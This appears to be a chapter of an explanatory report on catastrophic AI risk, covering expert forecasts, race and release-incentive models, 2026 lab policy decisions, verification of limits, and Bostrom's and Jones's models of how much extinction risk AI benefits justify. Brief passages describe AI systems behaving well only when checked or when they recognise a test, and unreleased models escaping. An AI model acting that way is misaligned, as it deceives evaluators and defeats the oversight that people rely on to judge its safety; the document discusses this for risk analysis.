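A better measure of AI's contribution is the risk that would disappear if AI did not help. Suppose that, in the invented example, a quarter of the AI-designed attacks would have succeeded anyway with older methods. AI would then be responsible for 1.5 of those two percentage points. But this figure isn't enough to decide where to spend money. Comparing how much risk particular measures would remove is more useful for that, and it avoids the argument about labels. A vaccine that stopped all the engineered pathogens would remove four percentage points of risk, while a safeguard that stopped AI from helping attackers would remove at most 1.5.

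### Accident and misuse in two expert studies

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about harm on two very different scales. The smaller was an event driven by AI that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were more worried than experts about harm on this scale, although in 2022 they had been much less worried than experts about extinction.

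Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems that use AI. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower. Cyberattacks are usually deliberate too, so the ranking doesn't clearly put accidents above misuse. It also can't show which route is more likely to threaten humanity, because it covers events as small as one plane crash, which nobody needs to defeat the world's defences to cause.

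The larger event was a global catastrophe related to AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The institute described two possible worlds for 2030. In one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
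|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the estimate is five times as high for both 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Forecasters mainly explained this by saying that governments and societies would have less time to adapt, which applies to both accidents and attacks. Some expected smaller incidents to make governments act before anything so large could happen. These figures don't separate accidents from attacks either.

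Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks over the next five years, but experts rated the severity only of those they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

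A catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or some equally serious harm that is harder to count. According to the scale published by MIT FutureTech, a research group that worked on the study, authoritarian lock-in qualified. The averages below are for a world that adds no new protections against AI risks and for one that adds practical, cost-effective ones:

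| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | No new protections | With practical protections |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% |

Weapons and cyberattacks, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, come slightly ahead of misalignment. The difference is too small to mean much, since the margin of error on the 21% runs from about 15 to 28%. The experts also expected protections to reduce the two risks by similar amounts, nine and eight percentage points. "Dangerous capabilities" doesn't separate the routes, because it covers abilities that could do harm through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-assisted biological weapon could belong there as well as under weapons, so adding the rows would count some catastrophes twice.

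The figures are high even for such a broad definition. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of a major AI-driven event by 2050 at 62%, and thought that if one happened by then, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. This gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that might kill only 50 people. The Delphi experts thought catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone was more likely than that by 2030. Their definition included damage to rights and democracy, which explains some of the gap. Many of them also specialised in the risk they were rating, and some had put themselves forward for the study, so they may have been more worried than other experts.

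## Why well-meaning developers might release a dangerous system

Most AI developers mean well, and many worry about catastrophe. They might still release a dangerous system, because the benefits look large and the danger is uncertain. A developer who expects a release to bring a fortune or a cure for cancer will accept doubts about its safety that would make them cancel a less promising one.

Suppose a disaster would cost a company everything it has, say $100 billion. If a safe release would earn $1 billion, releasing is profitable on average only when the chance of disaster is below about 1%. If a safe release would earn $50 billion, releasing is profitable at any chance below 33%. Most of the harm from a worldwide disaster would fall on other people, so it wouldn't appear in the company's accounts. A conscientious developer would count that harm, but also the patients a new drug might save.

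### Investment in AI and in viruses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it, think these incentives set AI apart from other dangers. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they point out that investors aren't putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses, and that supervirus engineers don't earn millions a year. Private companies aren't competing to build bigger nuclear weapons either, and although nuclear power makes money, a power station is very different from a bomb.

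Spending on AI has gone far beyond tens of billions of dollars. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expected to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026. For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. Not all of the $828 billion is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets, but AI explains most of the recent growth. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta is nearly three times its level two years earlier.

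Companies have also committed to large future spending. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have made commitments of that size for data centres, leases and energy. A company that has borrowed against future sales needs something to sell, which makes it harder to delay a product because of one worrying test.

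Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to power stations that earn more the further they enrich their uranium, until at some unknown level they ignite the atmosphere. The comparison holds only if the danger arrives suddenly. If AI failures get worse gradually, developers will see some of them in time and lose customers over them. The contrast with viruses applies only to private investors, since governments have paid for deadly germs, including the anthrax that leaked at Sverdlovsk. The contrast still supports the claim that ordinary commerce is pushing AI forward, but not the other technologies that might end humanity.

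### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers who care only about the common good can release systems that they should have withheld. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's net benefit and acts if the estimate is positive. Although the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, one positive estimate is enough for the action to happen, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. In 1859, for example, many Australian landowners could have imported wild rabbits. One of them, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants stripped large parts of the country.

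Suppose several developers have each built a similar dangerous system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. As with independent attackers, the chance that at least one of *n* developers releases its system is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten developers and 64% for twenty.

Developers' mistakes, like their accidents, are linked in practice. In the next table, each developer still has a 5% chance of being wrong. The middle row assumes that there is a 3% chance that a shared test misses the danger, making every developer wrong, and that the remaining mistakes are independent.

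| Source of the mistakes | At least one of ten releases | At least one of twenty releases | At least six of ten vote to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | 40% | 64% | 0.0003% |
| Partly a shared test | 21% | 36% | 3% |
| Entirely a shared test | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Shared mistakes weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also prevent developers from solving it by pooling their evidence or voting. Either method almost eliminates the risk when the developers judge independently. But if they all trust the same flawed test, a vote only repeats the test's error, and all ten may release the system.

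Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that developers who can't consult each other each ask what it would mean to be the only one who thinks the system safe, and demand stronger evidence before releasing it. In their worked example, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but if four people could each act, each should wait until their estimate is one standard deviation of the usual error above zero. Developers can also defer to a law or an institution, though national laws leave the most permissive country to decide for the rest.

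The unilateralist's curse also applies when a single developer can block an action. If an agreement to hold back needs every developer's signature, the developer with the lowest opinion of it can prevent it by refusing to sign.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. If Galileo had deferred to his peers, he would have kept quiet, and so would Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a little recklessness helped. Reversibility seems a better reason to treat AI differently. Astronomers could have dropped Galileo's theory if it had been wrong, but a superintelligence may be impossible to recall once released.

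### Two models of a race

The curse can arise without rivalry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds rivalry by modelling *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, set by chance, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

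Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the losers, where *e* is the losers' enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At *e* = 0 the losers don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

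*s* × *e* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If that value is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with *μ*, because a higher *μ* makes skill matter more than cutting corners.

Putting *μ* = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
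|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Development is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. The advice to share information still applies to evidence that a type of system is dangerous, because that evidence corrects mistakes, whereas news of who is ahead speeds up the race. A published test result can have both effects.

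The model leaves out a great deal. There is one prize, the teams can't make binding agreements, customers and courts play no part, and caution always slows a team down. The percentages illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets a bleaker result from two players who would suffer equally in a catastrophe. Let *V* be the value of a working system, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* each player's loss in a catastrophe, *I* the cost of releasing, and *S* the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The payoffs are:

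- First to release: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term (1 − *π*)*D* is the same in both lines, so it does not affect a player's choice between going first and going second. Suppose *V* = 50, *π* = 90%, *D* = 1,000, *I* = 10 and *S* = 0. Going first is worth 45 − 100 − 10 = −65, and going second is worth −100. Both players therefore want to go first, although each would get 0 if nobody released anything.

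Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". It runs from *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which is 11 here, to (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*)*π*), which is 122. Doubling *D* raises the upper end to 233 and leaves the lower end at 11, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players release at an expected loss.

This assumes that if one player holds back, the other certainly won't. Suppose instead that the other releases with probability *r*. Waiting then has an average payoff of −100*r*, which is better than −65 whenever *r* is below 65%. If *D* doubles, waiting is better whenever *r* is below about 82%, so a larger catastrophe does deter release in this case. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players can still choose to cooperate and restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. He answers that once a race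 is under way, each side should expect the other to keep going.

The dispute is therefore largely over what rivals believe about each other, and those beliefs can change. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

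Good intentions can strengthen a developer's incentive to release first. If a developer thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, coming second means a loss of 200 in the invented case instead of 100. The developer would then rather release first even if its system had no value. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", and it is largest for the people who fear catastrophe most. Two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

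Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A regulator could make developers post a deposit and lose it if they release a system without independent safety certification. To close the gap completely, the deposit would have to be 2*D*, or 2,000 in the example, which is forty times what the system is worth. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this, but a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize, but in the example the second player would need about 48% of it.

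### Decisions about release in 2026

Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy that it would stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is Tan's argument for the case where *r* is close to 1.

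In the February policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections that Anthropic doesn't yet match. The first situation resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes full precautions only with a comfortable lead. Neither situation covers the dangerous case of a close race against careless rivals.

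Anthropic's announcement gave the further reasons that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for a single company. The policy also acknowledged that the situation Anthropic feared had "not yet arisen". The weakness in its reasoning is that when one company gives up its promise to pause, rivals watching it have a reason to expect less restraint, which raises the *r* in their calculations too.

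OpenAI's behaviour fits the race models less well. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The description of the cost is OpenAI's own, but in those models a player certain that its rivals would continue would not have paused at all.

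By November some employees wanted to go further. More than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies or even stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost and had already delayed training one model to improve security.

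Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still escape or be stolen. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. A company could also use the model to build a stronger one, and fewer outsiders would be able to see what was happening.

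Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to AI's intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, measured before its later training. The laboratories would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

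Both race models lack an agreement like this, but rivals have to be able to check it. The Rupture Brief points out that the OpenAI essays name no outside verifier. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that each laboratory measures the score on its own private code, so the results aren't comparable. Laboratories could also stay under the limit and make up the difference with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same score on Kaplan's measure, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. In his post, Kaplan raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

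### Reasons to expect restraint

Market pressure sometimes favours caution. A bank will stop paying for an assistant that invents transactions, and a company that fears lawsuits will test for faults that might cause one. Companies can also copy their rivals' safety practices. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. It also says that its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse came at a reasonable cost.

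However, customers can only punish the faults they see, so a model that behaves well whenever somebody checks would keep them happy. Lawsuits are also a limited deterrent, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could recover at most 1% of it. Markets and courts are therefore likely to do a lot to prevent ordinary accidents but much less to prevent the largest ones.

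Ord thinks analysts rely too much on incentives. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said that between about 1880 and 1920 intellectuals of every kind assumed that people would redesign future generations as soon as they knew how. People have since gained much of that ability, yet nobody is cloning humans or engineering superior ones. Ord says this is because people came to think it was wrong. He wants AI researchers to feel the same way about building systems whose reasoning nobody can monitor.

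The comparison is encouraging but has weak points. Eugenics lost its appeal partly through argument, but also because governments had sterilised people by force and Nazi Germany had murdered them. Small AI disasters might change opinion similarly, but nobody could learn from an existential one.

The norm has also failed at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. The damage was limited to a few children. A norm against building superintelligence might have to hold everywhere, because one violation could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too.

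Cloning a person brings little profit and no quick military advantage, whereas AI promises both. Companies already sell genetic screening of embryos, which parents will pay for. Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI because states wanted them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no system of inspections, and secretly kept making them. The Sverdlovsk leak eventually helped to reveal this.

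AI may be easier to inspect than germs, because the most advanced systems need huge numbers of specialised chips. Ord says many people who call an AI deal impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day. He suggests chips that report their own location, physical inspections, and matched cuts in computing power. As a precedent, he cites the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway for each other's spy planes to see.

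Ord would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. After a pause, development resumes unless somebody objects, whereas a moratorium continues until society decides there is a good case for ending it. If a moratorium lasted for years, people might come to see it as normal, and investors might stop investing in the expectation that it will end. But it could also provoke a backlash, or leave many developers waiting just below the limit with growing stocks of chips, ready to race as soon as it was lifted. Restricting the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment would slow the growth of those stocks, but wouldn't affect the chips developers already have. Ord thinks rival countries could agree to destroy some of these in equal numbers.

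## How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

A safe superintelligence might save more lives than any earlier technology, so accepting some danger to build one is not automatically reckless. It could cure diseases, slow ageing, and protect people from pandemics, wars and asteroids. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether these benefits are worth the danger, mainly because they disagree about whose lives to count and how quickly AI will become safer.

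### Which technology should come first

Yudkowsky (2006) made an early case for AI as protection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He argued that people tend to think of intelligence as what separates a professor from everybody else, when the gap between humans and mice matters more. They therefore underestimate both the good and the harm a superintelligence could do, and might overlook their best defence against the other existential risks.

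Yudkowsky ended the essay by arguing that at a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000, humanity has practically no chance of lasting another million years, and that even at one in a million the chance is only about 37%. He doubted that human institutions could ever be that careful. He saw smarter-than-human intelligence as the way out of this dangerous period, but also as "probably the single most dangerous risk we face".

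Yudkowsky also asked whether AI or nanotechnology should arrive first. A safe superintelligence would help people manage nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would provide more powerful computers, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to control. Bostrom had used the same asymmetry in 2002. In a passage quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he argued that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, and that getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them. He returned to the order of arrival in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he expected superintelligence to almost eliminate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics.

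Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction and some other new technology carries 5%. If the other technology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the other danger, the total is 10%. That advantage shrinks if superintelligence only halves the other danger, which makes the total about 12%. It reverses if researchers use the extra time before a later superintelligence to reduce the AI risk from 10% to 5%, because facing the other technology first then carries a total risk of 9.75%, slightly less than 10%.

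Because natural risks are so low, most of the protection would have to be against human-made dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom's book calls these state risks, because they build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous situation. The danger from superintelligence is mostly a step risk, which people face once, during the transition. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to the book, Bostrom thought the state risks before superintelligence were low compared with the step risk, which favours taking time to prepare. The guide suggests doubting this because of the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that would explain why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations. If civilisations usually destroy themselves before they build superintelligence, waiting is more dangerous than it looks. But the obstacle might equally lie far in the past, for example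 in the origin of life, so this is weak evidence either way.

People have overestimated the danger of waiting before. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and wanted some kind of superhuman intelligence as soon as possible. No such war happened, and a government that had believed the forecast might have rushed a very dangerous technology to escape nanotechnology weapons that still don't exist. Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI. That is compatible with the argument about order, because only a safe superintelligence would protect anyone.

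In the 2006 essay, Yudkowsky calls forgetting that condition the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them, because the system would also need a motive to bake them. Similarly, the fact that AI could cure cancer or kill everyone doesn't mean that it will.

Even a safe superintelligence might arrive too late to help with some problems. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that people can't always leave other challenges to future AI. If AI speeds up research, new weapons and new ways to seize power could appear before any AI is able and trusted to deal with them. Some opportunities also close early. Countries may find it easier to agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, and even wise advice from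 an AI can't restore that uncertainty after one country has won.

### The 97% limit

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view and asks when superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people who already exist. He thinks developing it is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the common comparison. The patient might die in surgery, but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine changes radically.

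In the simplest version, the world either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly life expectancy at birth minus a typical person's age. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would still die of accidents, but on average they would live about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

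If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

If success would give people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%.

The general formula also allows life to get better. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in each case. Launching immediately is better for the average person when

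*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

| Years of life after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The limit on acceptable risk depends almost entirely on whether superintelligence would stop ageing. If a launch that didn't kill everyone had only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise left them with 40, survivors would have 176 years on average and the limit would be 77%. This is still far above most estimates of the risk. For someone who thinks such long lives are practically impossible, the limit would be much closer to the one in the 60-year row.

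The formula treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40, but few people value their lives that way. Most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. To allow for this caution, Bostrom makes each additional year worth somewhat less than the one before, using a rate from research on how people value their own health. The adjustment doesn't change the result much. Applying his middle rate to the simple choice, with lifespans fixed at 40 and 1,400 years, lowers the limit from 97% to 93%. With 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls from 33% to 26%.

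### How long to wait

A limit of 97% doesn't mean anyone should launch a system with a 90% chance of killing everybody, because waiting a few years might make it much safer. But people who die in the meantime will never benefit.

The trade-off is easiest to see for a person who only wants to be alive after a successful launch. Let *m* be the yearly chance of dying from everything other than AI, *p* the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Waiting a short time lowers the risk at a rate of *r* × *p*. It also costs *m* × (1 − *p*), because a person who dies while waiting loses the chance of a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting pays until the two are equal:

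*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *m* ÷ *r*

With *m* = 2.5% and *r* = 10%, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 20%. If the risk starts at 40%, it takes about seven years to halve at that rate. The person's chance of living to see a successful launch is then 67%, compared with 60% for launching immediately. This calculation ignores the value of the years people live before the launch and the chance of dying after it.

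Bostrom's full formula includes both, and gives 7.2 years for the same case. The best wait in years is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Putting different values into the formula gives these waits:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
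|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast and very slow progress in reducing the risk can both favour an early launch. When the risk falls by 90% a year, it is soon low enough to launch, and when it falls by 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that even a 50% risk is worth taking immediately. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

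However, Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the near future. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The 2.5% figure comes from spreading 40 remaining years of life evenly, as if a child and a 90-year-old were equally likely to die this year. At 0.8%, the simplified calculation gives a wait of 17 years instead of seven, with a risk at launch of about 7%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait in this example is between seven and 17 years, which makes the model a much weaker argument for haste.

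Impatience and a better quality of life interact in a less obvious way. Bostrom's middle case discounts each future year by 3% compared with the year before. The next table uses his formulas for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year:

| Life after success | Best wait without discounting | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
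| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

If life after the launch is longer but no better, discounting favours delay, because the extra centuries count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before. If life would be much better, discounting favours speed, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. But even an infinitely good future would reduce the wait only to 3.6 years, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

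Safety work probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone has deployed it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself and use it to help them. After a year or so, the easy discoveries would run out. Bostrom sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If progress follows this pattern, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years at that late stage, and it can even be worth speeding up earlier development to get there sooner.

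The plan assumes that the first developer to reach advanced AI will be able to pause there. In the race models, a developer with close rivals often can't, and reaching that point sooner may also help the rivals reach it sooner.

Test results could help decide when to end the pause. Bostrom adds a series of tests in which a system with a 10% risk fails 10% of the time, and one with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time. If the risk stays constant, the safer system has a 73% chance of passing three tests, and the more dangerous one has a 0.8% chance. A system with a 20% risk would pass all three 51% of the time, so the tests can expose a very dangerous system but do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. These figures are also optimistic because they rely on a dangerous system not behaving better when it recognises a test. If it does behave better, a run of passes could shorten the pause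 when it should be longer.

Changes in the background death rate also affect the case for delaying superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting ten years does now. Good treatments for ageing would be a strong reason to delay. Bostrom thinks a sudden change is more likely to raise the death rate, because AI slightly weaker than superintelligence could spread biological weapons or cause a war long before new medicines finished their clinical trials.

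He also warns that a real pause could come too early, move the work to less careful countries or harden into a permanent ban. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. Ord, by contrast, prefers a moratorium because it doesn't end by default. An unnecessarily long ban is a serious loss for a person who expects to die within 20 years, but somebody concerned mainly with humanity's survival would consider launching too early much worse.

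### Extra income and extra years

Economic growth is a weaker reason than longer life to accept a risk of extinction, because each extra dollar matters less as people get richer. The economist Charles Jones examined this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his main example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year people use it. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has gained.

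Jones assumes that people initially value a year of life at about six times a year's income. Using AI for another year adds 10% to income and puts 1% of the value of life at stake. The two are equal when a year of life is worth ten times a year's income, so that is when society should stop. People reach that point as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for more money. How soon they reach it depends on how quickly extra income loses its value:

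| Value of each doubling of income | Time using AI | Final income | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the doubling before | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half the doubling before | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter of the doubling before | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The acceptable risk falls from about 33% to 4%, even though the assumptions about AI are the same. The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk were 2% instead of 1%, people should stop using AI once they value a year of life at five times a year's income. Since they already value it at six times, they should never start.

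Faster growth can't always compensate for the danger. With the preferences in the middle row, even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now. A person with those preferences should refuse any single gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, however much wealth it might bring.

Longer life changes the result because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. Suppose AI left incomes unchanged but cut the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%. If people also discount the future by 1% a year, the lower death rate alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction, or 50% without discounting. Jones also found that society could accept a much greater total risk if AI reduced mortality. Somebody who hopes mainly for cheaper goods and higher wages should therefore be far more cautious than somebody who expects a cure for ageing. Companies'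 revenue forecasts are little help in judging which hope is realistic.

### Counting future people

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on an impersonal view, a delay of several decades matters very little. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, starting a year late loses a billionth of that future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about ten million years. His 2026 paper doesn't contradict this, because it deliberately sets the impersonal view aside.

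The timing formula gives very different answers on the two views. On the impersonal view, the main reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys humanity before superintelligence can help. Individual deaths matter much less, since other people will be born. In the formula, *m* therefore becomes the yearly risk of extinction from everything other than AI. Ord's figures imply that this risk is about 7% per century, or 0.07% a year. If AI risk starts at 40% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 40 years, and the risk at launch is 0.7%. On the person-affecting view, the same example gave a wait of seven years and a risk of 20%.

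The forty-year estimate depends on safety work continuing to cut the risk at the same rate for decades. If progress stopped after ten years, there would be no reason to wait any longer, and the risk would still be about 15%. The background risk could also be much higher than Ord thinks. Either possibility would shorten the best delay, but neither would make the deaths of existing people the main consideration.

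A view between the two extremes can favour a long delay. Suppose people mostly care about those now alive, but would give up a tenth of their own chance of reaching a successful launch for the sake of future generations. In the same example, they could wait 17 years instead of seven, and the risk of extinction would fall from 20% to about 7%. A modest concern for the future makes this large difference to safety because the prospects of people now alive change slowly around the delay that is best for them.

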